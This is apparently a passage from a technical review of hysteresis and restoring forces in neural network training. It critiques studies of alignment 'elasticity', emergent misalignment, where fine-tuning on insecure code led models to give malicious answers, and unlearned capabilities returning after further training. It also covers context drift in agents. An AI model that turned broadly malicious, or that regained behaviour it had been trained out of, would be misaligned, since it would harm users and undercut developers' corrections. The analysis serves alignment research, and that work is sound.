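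Hysteresis in such theories depends on the network and the strength of weight decay. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* (1999) reports hysteresis in simulated learning, but for a network with a single unit, the transition disappeared once weight decay was strong enough. In the three-layer example, by contrast, weight decay makes the zero state stable.

The word "hysteresis" can also describe a system other than the training process. In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) studied a type of network that learns to generate data. They produced hysteresis loops by applying an outside field to a trained model, which changed what the model generated. The transitions during training were continuous.

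### How fast to sweep

A sweep that is too fast produces a loop even where there is only one stable state, as in the chains of models that train on each other's output. The problem is especially strong in the two-layer network because w has to grow from almost nothing. Suppose noise keeps w at about 0.001 while β is above 1, and the researcher then lowers β by 0.01 per unit of time. The skill should start to return at β = 1, but w doesn't reach half its resting value until β is about 0.77. If the sweep is a hundred times slower, w reaches that point at about β = 0.98.

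A very slow sweep can cause the opposite error, because noise has more time to push the network across the unstable state and close a real hysteresis loop. *Hysteresis, neural avalanches and critical behaviour near a first-order transition* (2019) illustrates this with a simulated network of firing neurons that has a quiet and an active state but does not learn. With little noise, the network switched states at different input levels depending on whether the input was rising or falling. It switched when the typical lifetime of a state became shorter than the sweep time. With more noise, it jumped back and forth between the states several times in a single run.

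Researchers should therefore repeat the sweep at several speeds. If the loop comes only from lag, its width shrinks towards zero as the sweep slows. If it comes from two stable states and the noise is weak, the width levels off at a value that hardly depends on the speed.

### Networks that kept what new ones could not learn

In *Geometry of Learning*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) trained small nonlinear networks at a series of increasing values of β. They first started each network with the previous network's weights, then repeated the series with new random weights for each network. The networks had 15 units in each hidden layer and had to predict one number from two others, with all three closely correlated.

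The networks with two hidden layers behaved much like the three-layer example. Carried weights stayed in the accurate state up to a higher β. Newly initialised networks switched to the trivial state, with all weights near zero, at a lower β. Close to the threshold, some of the new networks became accurate and others did not, although they had the same β. (The appendix at one point calls the switch without carried weights "delayed", but its explanation and its later description both place the switch at a lower β.)

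Ersoy and Wiesner call this hysteresis, but they describe only half of the hysteresis loop. They report increasing β, but not lowering it again to see where a network in the trivial state recovers. Their comparison shows that the starting weights affect the outcome at the same β, as they would if there were two stable states. However, a slow escape from the region near zero could produce the same result if training stopped too soon.

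The abstract of the May 2025 version of the paper also gets the effect of depth backwards. It places the abrupt transition in networks with one hidden layer and the continuous one in deeper networks. The main text and the experiments show the opposite, in agreement with Ziyin and Ueda and with the worked example.

In a follow-up, *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) again carried the weights forward while raising β, using networks that recognise handwritten digits and have two hidden layers of 128 units. The error jumped at five main points, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks with different starting weights gave curves that coincided. The jumps stayed in the same places at a tenfold higher learning rate, which makes it less likely that the training procedure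 caused them.

Ersoy and colleagues also measured the curvature of the error, without the penalty, near the fourth jump. In one direction it fell below zero just before the transition, as it should at a fold. In the three-layer example, the curvature of the error turns negative at β ≈ 0.44, and at 0.472 it exactly cancels the positive curvature of the penalty, leaving no restoring force. But they did not measure how quickly the network recovered from a disturbance, and again they only raised β. The obvious next step is to lower β from beyond the fourth jump and see whether the lost digits return at the same β at which they disappeared. The code is public and the networks are small, so this experiment would be easy to run.

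### Two groups of results from the same recipe

Evidence from language models comes mainly from training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers. They used 200 seeds for each model size, training on sequences of up to 35 digits and testing on sequences of 40. At many sizes, the scores fell into two groups, one high and one low.

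As the models got larger, the most common score jumped. The share of models with more than 20% accuracy grew gradually, except for a sharp rise between two and three layers. A developer who trained only one model at each size could see smooth or sudden improvement, depending on the random seeds.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, to random weights and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one group scored near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%,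 all 80 models scored about 25% or higher.

The choice of metric alone does not explain the two groups. At the 10% mixture, Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of values departs from the closest single-peaked distribution, to the models' loss on MMLU. The test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001), but the loss on the general training text had one smooth peak across the seeds.

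A third experiment taught small models to turn English statements into questions. The training questions fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one that moves the first auxiliary verb. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, six-layer models mostly scored 100% and sometimes 0%, while three-layer models clustered around 70%. Here only the larger models split into groups, because the smaller ones applied neither rule consistently.

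### Why two groups may not be two stable states

Some networks that seem to have failed may only need more training. In the three-layer example, this can happen even without regularization (β = 0), where every network with a positive starting weight eventually reaches w = 1. A network that starts at 0.02 takes about 17 units of time to get most of the way, and one that starts at 0.01 takes about 33. If training stops at 20, the first has learned the task and the second is still at 0.025. With enough starting weights on both sides of the cutoff between these outcomes, a histogram of the results would show two groups, though only one is at a stable state.

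Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that timing varies a great deal in language models. They examined saved copies of Pythia models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. For each task, they gave the model one prompt and looked for the training step at which the correct next token first became the model's most likely answer.

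On a task that required repeating a sequence of digits, some of the smaller models had not succeeded by the last training step (143,000). All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million succeeded, but at widely varying steps, and larger models succeeded earlier on average. If training had stopped earlier, some of these successes would have counted as failures. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

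The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, several attention heads went from attending widely to focusing on the relevant tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues inserted the later attention patterns into the copy saved just before the jump, this closed most of the performance gap between the two copies. They also found that a model did not go back to a wrong answer after it had first succeeded. This is consistent with a stable state, but they did not remove the conditions under which the skill had appeared.

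One of their artificial tasks could provide a stronger test. A small transformer had to compute each output bit from 8 of 16 input bits and made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct bits, it solved the task in under 1,000. An experimenter could remove this bias once the network had learned the task, then continue training. If the network kept its solution while unaided networks made no progress, both states would have persisted under the same conditions. The experimenter would still need to train the unaided networks for much longer to check that they don't eventually solve the task.

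A different explanation fits the models that learned to form questions. Both rules gave the right answers on the training questions, so those examples exerted little or no pull from one rule towards the other. Chance may have determined early in training which rule each model followed, and the models may then have kept that rule because no force moved them away from it. Something similar could apply to the addition models, since the 40-digit test lay outside the training data, in which case neither group would be at a stable state.

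To tell these cases apart, researchers could take networks from both groups, disturb their weights slightly and train them further under identical conditions. If there are two stable states, each network would return to its own group. Researchers could also start networks from weights between the groups and look for a boundary between those that move to one group and those that move to the other.

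Finding only one group doesn't prove that there is only one stable state either. At β = 0.3, the three-layer network has two stable states, but if all the random starting weights are below 0.3, every network fails to learn. Starting from weights trained at a lower β would reveal the learned state.

### What the spread across seeds measures

Rising variance across seeds could be a warning sign of a fold. But when the results form two groups, most of the variance comes from the distance between the groups. If a share p of the runs succeed and the groups are a distance D apart, the variance between them is

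D²p(1 − p)

The standard deviation across runs is largest when half of them succeed. If failed models score 5% and successful ones 85%, it is 24 points when one run in ten succeeds, 40 when half do, and 24 again when nine in ten do. This calculation doesn't involve a recovery rate. The runs are independent, and a small disturbance could die away equally fast in all of them.

The spread across networks can even fall while recovery is slowing. In the three-layer example with random starts between 0 and 1, the standard deviation across networks is 0.29 at β = 0.1, rises to 0.40 at β = 0.3 and falls to 0.32 at β = 0.47. Between β = 0.3 and β = 0.47, the recovery rate of the learned state drops from 4.2 to 0.3. If training adds a little noise, the variance among the networks that learned rises about thirteenfold over that range, but this rise doesn't show in the overall spread. Analysts looking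 for critical slowing down should therefore separate the groups and measure the variance inside each.

A wide spread may still be useful for forecasting. Zhao and colleagues found that runs often split into two groups at model sizes below the one at which most succeeded. A developer who sees a few successes among many failures therefore has reason to expect larger models to succeed more often. This forecast relies on the trend in the success rate and does not require a fold or a restoring force.

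### Lasting effects of early training

Experiments on warm-starting, where training begins from previously trained weights, show that a network's training history can matter even when the final training conditions are the same. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the training data about as well as networks trained on all the data from the start, but they did worse on new images. Shrinking the old weights and adding noise before the second stage removed most of the disadvantage.

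In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained networks on blurred images and then switched to sharp ones. If the blurring lasted too long, the networks never fully caught up, even after long training on sharp images. Turning the images upside down for the same early period did no lasting harm. The term "critical period" comes from research on animals, in which poor vision early in life can cause permanent damage that the same deprivation later would not.

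Earlier training can also help a model learn. Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial sequences before training them on ordinary text. With four seeds, these models learned to complete repeated phrases earlier than models that started from random weights, even after counting the extra training. Another skill, continuing numbered lists, did not consistently appear earlier. The experiment ended after 5,000 steps on text, so it does not show whether the two kinds of model would eventually reach the same state.

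All of these experiments can be explained without two separate stable states. Large networks usually have many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well. If those solutions form a connected valley with a flat floor, a network can stay wherever earlier training left it because there is almost no slope. Ersoy and colleagues found such valleys in their digit classifiers. They added a pull on independently trained networks towards the weights of another one. A strength of around one millionth was enough to move a network along the valley, and its error hardly changed as it moved.

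In a flat valley, even a small change in conditions can shift a network permanently, whereas with a fold the change must pass a threshold. Researchers could distinguish the two by varying how far a sweep goes before turning back. If the final state shifts a little further with each longer sweep, a flat valley is the more likely explanation. If short sweeps cause no lasting change and all sweeps beyond some point end in the same new state, the network probably has a fold.

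## Disturbing a trained model and watching whether it returns

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, to teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests or do a particular job. Later fine-tuning can undo some of this, and several research groups describe this as the model springing back. If a model really did spring back, it would have a restoring force, and researchers could monitor its recovery rate for critical slowing down.

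The state here is the model's weights, or the behaviour they produce. Frozen weights do not change, so a disturbed model can return to its earlier state only through more training. The data used for that training largely determine what the experiment measures.

### How to displace the weights and measure the return

An experimenter would start with several copies of a finished model. They would fine-tune some copies towards a behaviour, fine-tune others away from it, add random noise to the weights of a third group, and leave the rest unchanged. They would then train all the copies on the same data, which neither encourage nor discourage the behaviour, while measuring the behaviour at intervals.

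Let b be the strength of the behaviour on an open-ended scale such as log-odds, and b* its value before the disturbance. If the data are not quite neutral and push b at a constant speed u, then

db/dt = −λ(b − b*) + u

The undisturbed copies follow the same equation, so subtracting their b from the disturbed copy's removes u and leaves a gap that shrinks at the recovery rate λ. Suppose there is no restoring force (λ = 0), b* is 0, and the data raise b by 1 per unit of time. After 10 units, a copy displaced to −10 is back at 0, which looks like recovery, but the undisturbed copies have risen from 0 to 10, so the gap is still 10. An experimenter who measures b as a percentage could miss this, because undisturbed copies that already score 100% cannot rise.

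Corrective data cause a worse problem, because they usually train the model toward a target T. The push is then −k(b − T), and the gap shrinks at a rate of λ + k. If λ is 0.01 and k is 0.5, the gap halves every 1.4 units of time, compared with every 69 on neutral data. Subtracting the undisturbed copies does not help, because every copy is moving toward T. The experimenter could instead estimate λ by mixing smaller and smaller amounts of corrective data into the neutral data and extrapolating the recovery rate to zero corrective data.

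To look for a second stable state, the experimenter would increase the displacement until some copies settled somewhere else instead of returning.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety basin" for the region of weights around a safety-trained model in which the model still refuses harmful requests. Earlier work by Peng and colleagues found that safety collapses abruptly at the edge of this region. Researchers map the region by changing the weights and testing the model with no training in between, so a model near the edge need not move back towards the centre. The term can cause confusion here because a system in one of the valleys that ecologists describe would move back.

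### The claim that language models are elastic

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make the best-known claim of a restoring force in trained models. They say that language models are elastic in two ways. Pre-trained models tend to keep their original distribution of outputs (resistance), and fine-tuned models tend to return to that distribution under reverse fine-tuning (rebound), faster the more thoroughly they were fine-tuned. They formally define a model as elastic if a simple operation with a much smaller dataset can bring it back close to where it started. This definition allows a second dataset to drive the model back, unlike a spring, which returns on its own when released.

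In their theoretical argument, Ji and colleagues treat a model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. The model compresses three datasets together: a large one for pre-training, a small one for alignment (training the model to behave as people intend), and an even smaller one that acts as the disturbance. They assume that text has only two kinds of token, that larger models capture longer stretches of text perfectly, and that probabilities in the three datasets independently follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. They conclude that as the disturbance grows, the fit to the alignment data worsens much faster than the fit to the pre-training data, in proportion to the ratio of the two datasets' sizes.

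They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKLᵢ is the change in the distance between the model's distribution and that dataset's.

The theorem compares models trained on different mixtures, so it describes a response curve, not how a model changes over time. In real fine-tuning, each update uses only the current batch of data. The trillions of pre-training tokens shaped the weights, but they exert no force once the developer stops training on them.

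The direction of the effect in the 2024 version also looks doubtful. Suppose the pre-training dataset is 100 times the size of the alignment dataset, and each piece of text is equally likely to have half or one and a half times the average probability in each dataset. Under the independence assumption, a calculation gives the expected hundredfold difference in speed, but the loss on the alignment data falls. This is because the mixture is almost entirely pre-training data, which fits the alignment data badly, and adding a third, unrelated source makes the mixture's probabilities slightly more even.

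### Experiments on resistance and rebound

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of each model during fine-tuning. They trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones, then compared the training losses. The table gives the results for the first and third versions.

| Fine-tuning data | Direction | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
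|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | Back | 0.1666 | 0.1835 | 0.2341 |
| | Forward | 0.2346 | 0.2345 | 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | Back | 0.2011 | 0.1825 | 0.2393 |
| | Forward | 0.2542 | 0.2429 | 0.2898 |
| Safe answers | Back | 0.2845 | 0.2464 | 0.2277 |
| | Forward | 0.2883 | 0.2606 | 0.2709 |

Going back to an earlier version gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, including those between neighbouring versions, though one difference was only 0.0002. However, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model moved more easily. If the earlier versions gave more uniform answers, those answers would be more predictable, and any model would reach a lower loss on them.

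To test for rebound, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but their positivity fell faster once the negative reviews began and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off. Safety training gave a similar pattern. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models (tested at 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training (compared at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). Rebound also occurred in a model with 72 billion parameters and in models that saw the negative reviews first.

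In all of these tests, the recovery data itself pushed the model back towards its earlier state. A more positive model makes larger errors on negative reviews, so training on them should reduce its positivity faster even if nothing pulls it back to its pre-trained state. In the equation above, k represents this effect, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of k from that of λ.

The models' change of order is harder to explain with a spring. If the score described the whole state, one model could not overtake another in the same training, because once their scores met they would be in the same state and would move together. Unless the result is due to noise, the weights must retain some effect of the training history that the score does not measure.

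### A restoring force or ordinary forgetting?

Neural networks often forget a small dataset when they train on other data. If forgetting is all that happens, a model should return to its earlier behaviour when it trains on its original data or similar data, and drift in no preferred direction when it trains on unrelated data. A restoring force in the weights themselves would bring the model back whatever data it trained on.

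Bach and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and measured each model's distance (KL divergence) from the pre-trained and the safety-trained distributions. They selected examples by gradient size, which measures how strongly an example would change the weights.

| Model | Examples | Distance from pre-trained | Distance from safety-trained |
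|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Models that moved further from the safety-trained distribution were closer to the pre-trained one, as elasticity predicts. But most of the examples with large gradients had short answers, where the safety-trained model would have written at length. If pre-trained models also tend to answer briefly, the data itself pushed the models towards the pre-trained distribution. Bach and colleagues also checked whether large gradients pointed from the safety-trained weights back to the pre-trained ones. They found a modest association in the last layers (effect sizes of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle ones, and call this evidence preliminary.

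Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to the neutral protocol by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on safe answers and then on Alpaca, which has little to do with safety. The models lost some of their safety training, and lost it faster if the safe answers had been less varied. Ordinary forgetting also predicts this apparent return without a deliberate push, because Huang and colleagues had trained every model on Alpaca before the experiment began. The second round therefore restored the conditions that had produced the starting state.

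The theory divides the change in behaviour into a rebound force, which depends on the model's current outputs, and a driving force, which depends on the data. In the simplest case, where aligned and misaligned answers are equally varied, the rebound force is proportional to 1 − 2S, where S is the share of aligned answers, so it pushes S towards 50% whatever the model did before fine-tuning. The two forces add up to the prediction error, which is the difference between the data and the model's predictions. They cancel on data that the model already predicts correctly, and its behaviour doesn't change.

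Ordinary forgetting therefore explains the existing experimental results at least as well as a restoring force in the weights does. A model can still have a restoring force while it trains on a fixed mixture of data, but that force depends on both the weights and the data, so it changes when the developer changes the data.

### Into emergent misalignment and back

Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic disturbance. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and then tried to reverse it.

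They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then continued with either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the share of misaligned answers was down to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. (That makes 140 examples, though the text of the paper gives 120 and its summary table 200.)

Several features of the experiment inflate the ratio of 6,000 to 140 that suggests hysteresis. The 6,000 examples are the length of the whole run, not the point at which misalignment appeared. Fine-tuning normally used batches of 64, so the run took about 94 steps, less than three times as many as the return. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models and reports that models mastered the fine-tuning task before they became misaligned. Part of a long run may therefore contribute nothing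 to the onset of misalignment.

Needing different amounts of data to misalign a model and to realign it would not show hysteresis. Suppose bad data raise the log-odds of a misaligned answer steadily from −10 to −2 over 6,000 examples, and good data lower them at the same speed. Misaligned answers pass 1% after about 4,050 bad examples, but fall below 1% again after only about 1,950 good ones. There is no second stable state here, and the amounts differ because the training on bad data stopped soon after misalignment became visible.

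A test for hysteresis would vary the share of bad examples in the training data and compare models that start aligned with models that start misaligned. Wang and colleagues did the first half by training the original GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with different mixtures. They found misalignment at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. The second half would be to train already misaligned models on the same mixtures. If these models stayed misaligned at 10% bad health advice, for example, while models that started aligned stayed aligned however long they trained, both states would be stable at that mixture. Wang and colleagues retrained the misaligned model only on entirely correct data. It became aligned again, so the misaligned state does not persist at 0% incorrect answers.

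The health advice was not neutral either. When Wang and colleagues artificially strengthened an internal feature associated with toxic characters, the model's loss rose on almost all of the correct-advice datasets, so training on correct advice pushes against that feature even when the topic is new. The feature weakened during the health training but did not return to its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Even that model had not fully returned to baseline on some broader measures of misbehaviour after 180 steps.

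Two follow-ups give conflicting evidence about how specific the recovery data must be. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) paired each of 12 sources of misalignment with each of 12 sets of aligned data in Qwen2.5-14B, and also tested two other models. Misalignment was low after training on most of the aligned sets, whatever had caused it. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) retrained misaligned models on skills with no obvious link to alignment. Retraining a skill reduced misalignment when the bad data had damaged that skill. Models misaligned by bad medical advice had not lost one of the skills, and retraining it did not restore their alignment. This result is evidence against a general restoring force, which should have acted during any further training.

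Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for hysteresis directly. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad, then good, then bad financial advice, and also on the opposite sequence. The misaligned model recovered within 40 good examples and then stayed aligned through the second round of bad advice. This apparent lasting effect of earlier training depended on a difference in length, because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared too.

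Rao and colleagues used a setup from Turner and colleagues' 2025 study of small, simple cases of emergent misalignment. They say that study reported a sharp internal transition at the onset but did not examine the return, so it gives no return threshold to compare with the onset threshold. In their own runs, they did not find that the transition reliably coincided with misaligned behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* compares two solutions a model can learn from harmful data, and reports that the broadly misaligned one is "measurably more stable and more efficient" than the narrow one. This could help explain why misalignment spreads beyond the training topic, but a fold between aligned and misaligned behaviour would also require the aligned state to be stable under the same data.

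### Is faster relearning a second stable state?

People often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, which psychologists call savings. Huang and colleagues found something similar in language models and named it rehearsal priming. They trained models on a behaviour, reversed it, and then trained them on it again. To make the comparison fair, they began the last stage from versions that scored close to the original baseline. Models with a longer first stage changed faster when trained on the same data again. This held for positive and negative film reviews, safe answers and emergent misalignment, with three seeds each.

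Models that have recovered from misalignment can therefore relapse more quickly than their scores suggest. But a head start does not require a second stable state. Consider a network with two weights, u and v, whose output is uv and should be 1. Training follows

du/dt = (1 − uv)v, dv/dt = (1 − uv)u

A new network with u = v = 0.01 has an output of 0.0001 and takes 5.7 units of time to reach 0.9. If some procedure reduces v to 0.0001 in a trained network with u = v = 1 and leaves u unchanged, the network loses the skill. Its output is then also 0.0001, so no test of its output could distinguish it from the new network. But it takes only 1.5 units to reach 0.9, because u is still large.

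Nothing holds u at 1. If training now aims for an output of zero, u stays near 1 only because almost no force acts on it, and it changes by about one hundred-millionth per unit of time. This is the flat valley from the experiments on training history. A weight decay of 0.01 would halve u about every 69 units of time, and the head start would fade as u shrank.

Researchers could test a language model in the same way by varying the amount of neutral training between forgetting and relearning. If the model's head start in relearning shrinks as the delay grows, the trace is fading. If the head start persists, researchers could disturb the weights slightly and see whether they return. This would help distinguish a stable state from a flat valley, since both can preserve a memory. The comparison also needs models that never learned the skill but received the same amount of other fine-tuning, because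 practice with the format alone could speed up learning.

Film-review sentiment is a matter of style, so these results are only indirect evidence about capabilities such as arithmetic or programming. Huang and colleagues suggest that their theory may also explain why models trained to forget knowledge, a process called unlearning, can regain it when they later train on harmless data. That would again fit the idea that unlearning suppressed the output but left much of the underlying mechanism in place. A capability that returns easily may look permanent to an outside observer, even though it stays absent unless someone retrains the model.

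### What a new model inherits

A successor trained from new random weights has none of these traces, because any head start, leftover misalignment or pull towards earlier behaviour exists only in the old weights. Training it on the same data, including the corrective data, could still reproduce the same behaviour.

A developer that reuses weights can also inherit traces of earlier fine-tuning, depending on which version it starts from. The base model from before fine-tuning has no such traces. DeepSeek started V3.2 from the last version of V3.1, so V3.2 could have inherited them even if they didn't show in V3.1's scores. OpenAI hopes to reuse the base of GPT-6.1 Astra. If Astra's problems came from later training, starting again from the base would remove them, but corrective fine-tuning of the finished model might only hide them. If they came from the base, every model built on it would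 start with them.

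## Disturbing a running agent and watching whether it returns

While an agent runs, its weights stay fixed but its state changes. The state is the text the model reads at each step and anything stored elsewhere. The scaffold keeps, shortens or discards parts of this state.

The original instructions could act as a restoring force, because the model rereads them before each reply. If each reply takes a share α of its style from the instructions and the rest from the previous reply, a deviation in style fades over successive replies, just as an error fades along a chain of models that each train partly on real data. If the scaffold shortens the conversation and drops the instructions, α falls to zero and the deviation stays.

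Studying recovery takes far fewer resources in a running agent than across model generations. A researcher can copy a conversation, change one message and continue both versions, and only has to generate the text.

### Does drift in a conversation settle down?

Language models sometimes lose track of their instructions during a long conversation, a problem known as context drift. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that this drift stops growing and settles at an equilibrium, where a restoring force holds it.

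They measured drift by comparing a model's predictions with those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that read the same conversation and the original goal. The divergence at each turn is

D = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

where q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to a possible output y, and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives it. D is zero when the two models agree. If one gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, D is 1.76.

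In the main controlled task, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. The instructions asked for exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. From the second turn on, the user made requests that increasingly conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote. In a second version, the researchers repeated the original rules at turns 3 and 6.

They also used τ-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer with a fixed goal and another plays a shop or airline agent. Here they measured the drift of the customer. Average divergence was between 5.8 and 6.9 for three open models, without a clear upward trend. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it by 6–12%. A judge model's ratings of how well the customer kept to its role and goal rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. (The text of the paper claims reductions in divergence of up to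 30%. These match another of its tables, where the values are more than ten times smaller, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

Drift stayed bounded in these short conversations, but that does not require a restoring force, because random values with no memory can stay bounded too.

### What the fitted slopes can show

Dongre and colleagues looked for a restoring force by regressing the change in divergence from one turn to the next on the current divergence. They took the negative slopes as a sign that divergence returns to equilibrium. But if the divergence at each turn were drawn independently, the slope would be −1, as with successive models, so a negative slope alone doesn't show a restoring force.

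The table gives their results for the rewriting task. The third column, 1 plus the slope, is the fraction of a deviation that would remain after one turn.

| Model and condition | Slope | Fraction remaining | Approximate standard error | R² | Fitted equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.049 | −0.05 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
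| Llama-3.1-70B, reminders | −1.007 | −0.01 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.432 | −0.43 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reminders | −2.444 | −1.44 | 1.01 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

The paper does not report standard errors, but they follow from the slopes and R² values if each regression used seven pairs of successive turns, the number in one eight-turn series. The paper's six rank correlations support that number because all are multiples of 1/28, as they must be for seven pairs without ties. With seven pairs, every slope is within 1.5 standard errors of −1.

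The other statistics also fit independent draws. In such a series, the present value explains half the variance of the next change, so R² should be about 0.5 and the correlation about −0.7. Dongre and colleagues cite R² values of 0.28–0.72 and rank correlations below −0.7 as support for a restoring force. (Two of the six correlations, −0.32 and −0.54, are in fact weaker than that.)

The problem is clearest with GPT-4.1. It is the reference model, so its series appears to compare GPT-4.1 with itself. This suggests that the measured divergence was noise, yet the regression still gave a slope of −0.957.

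Their theory assumes that a deviation shrinks each turn without changing sign, which requires a slope between −1 and 0. Only GPT-4.1's −0.957 is in that range. The slope of −2.444 contradicts the theory because it implies that a deviation of 1 unit becomes −1.4 on the next turn, then 2.1, then −3.0. The model would swing ever more widely around the fitted equilibrium of 17.6 instead of settling there. More likely, the reminders lowered the divergence at two points in a very short series, and the fitted slope reflects those drops rather than the model's own dynamics.

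The data do not prove that drift is memoryless either. With seven pairs, small-sample bias lowers the average slope for independent draws to about −1.14, close to the table's median of −1.15. But a process that retained half of each deviation would give about −0.86, which is also within the margin of error for most of these series.

The evidence on reminders is also mixed, since the fitted equilibrium fell for two models but rose for Llama-3.1-70B, from 14.8 to 15.7. A reminder stays in the conversation after the turn on which it appears, so it changes the conditions permanently rather than disturbing them briefly. The conditions were also changing anyway, because the user's requests grew more extreme each turn.

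A simple check is to shuffle the turns of each conversation in the existing logs and fit the slope again. If deviations faded gradually, the real order should give a shallower slope than the shuffled orders.

A better test would copy a conversation many times and replace the model's last reply in half the copies with one that breaks the rules. All copies would then continue with the same neutral requests. If drift is memoryless, the gap between the two groups disappears on the next turn. If a restoring force acts gradually, the gap shrinks over several turns, and if there is no restoring force, the gap remains. For Llama-3.1-70B, the unexplained variation from turn to turn had a standard deviation of 4.3. If the altered reply raised the divergence by 10 units, fifty copies in each group would be enough to estimate the fraction of the gap remaining after one turn to within about 0.09.

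Repeating the test with the original rules deleted from the context would show whether rereading them was what pulled the model back.

### Moving and staying moved

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) used undisturbed copies in this way. Kaplanski ran GPT-4o-mini in loops of 30 steps, feeding the model's output back to it as input, then inserted text partway through and checked where the loop ended. The study compared end points by converting the recent text into a list of numbers that represents its content and grouping similar texts into clusters.

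In the main setting, the scaffold added each reply to the end of the transcript. Two undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because the model picks its words partly at random. Without these paired controls, researchers would have attributed all such differences to the inserted text.

Inserting about 40 tokens of text that fitted the conversation made half the runs end in a different cluster. With more text, the share levelled off at 67%, which was 32 percentage points above the rate for undisturbed pairs. Neutral, off-topic text had hardly any effect.

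A run can leave its cluster, return and later drift away by chance, so a different end point does not show that the disturbance had a lasting effect. Kaplanski therefore also counted runs that left their cluster when the text arrived and were still outside it at the end, which is closer to a measure of recovery. The result depended on how much the scaffold retained.

| Memory | Inserted text | Left and still outside at the end | Still in the cluster they jumped to |
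|---|---|---|---|
| Last 12,000 characters | 400 tokens | 36% | 16% |
| Full history | 400 tokens | about 50% | below 50% |
| Full history | 1,500 tokens | 75–80% | 51% |

Comparing 36% with 75–80% exaggerates the effect of memory, because the larger figure also comes from a longer insertion. At 400 tokens, the figures are 36% and about 50%.

Undisturbed runs can also end in a different cluster, so even the 36% may include many runs that would have changed cluster without the disturbance. This measure does not subtract them. The right control would be the share of undisturbed runs that leave their cluster over the same steps.

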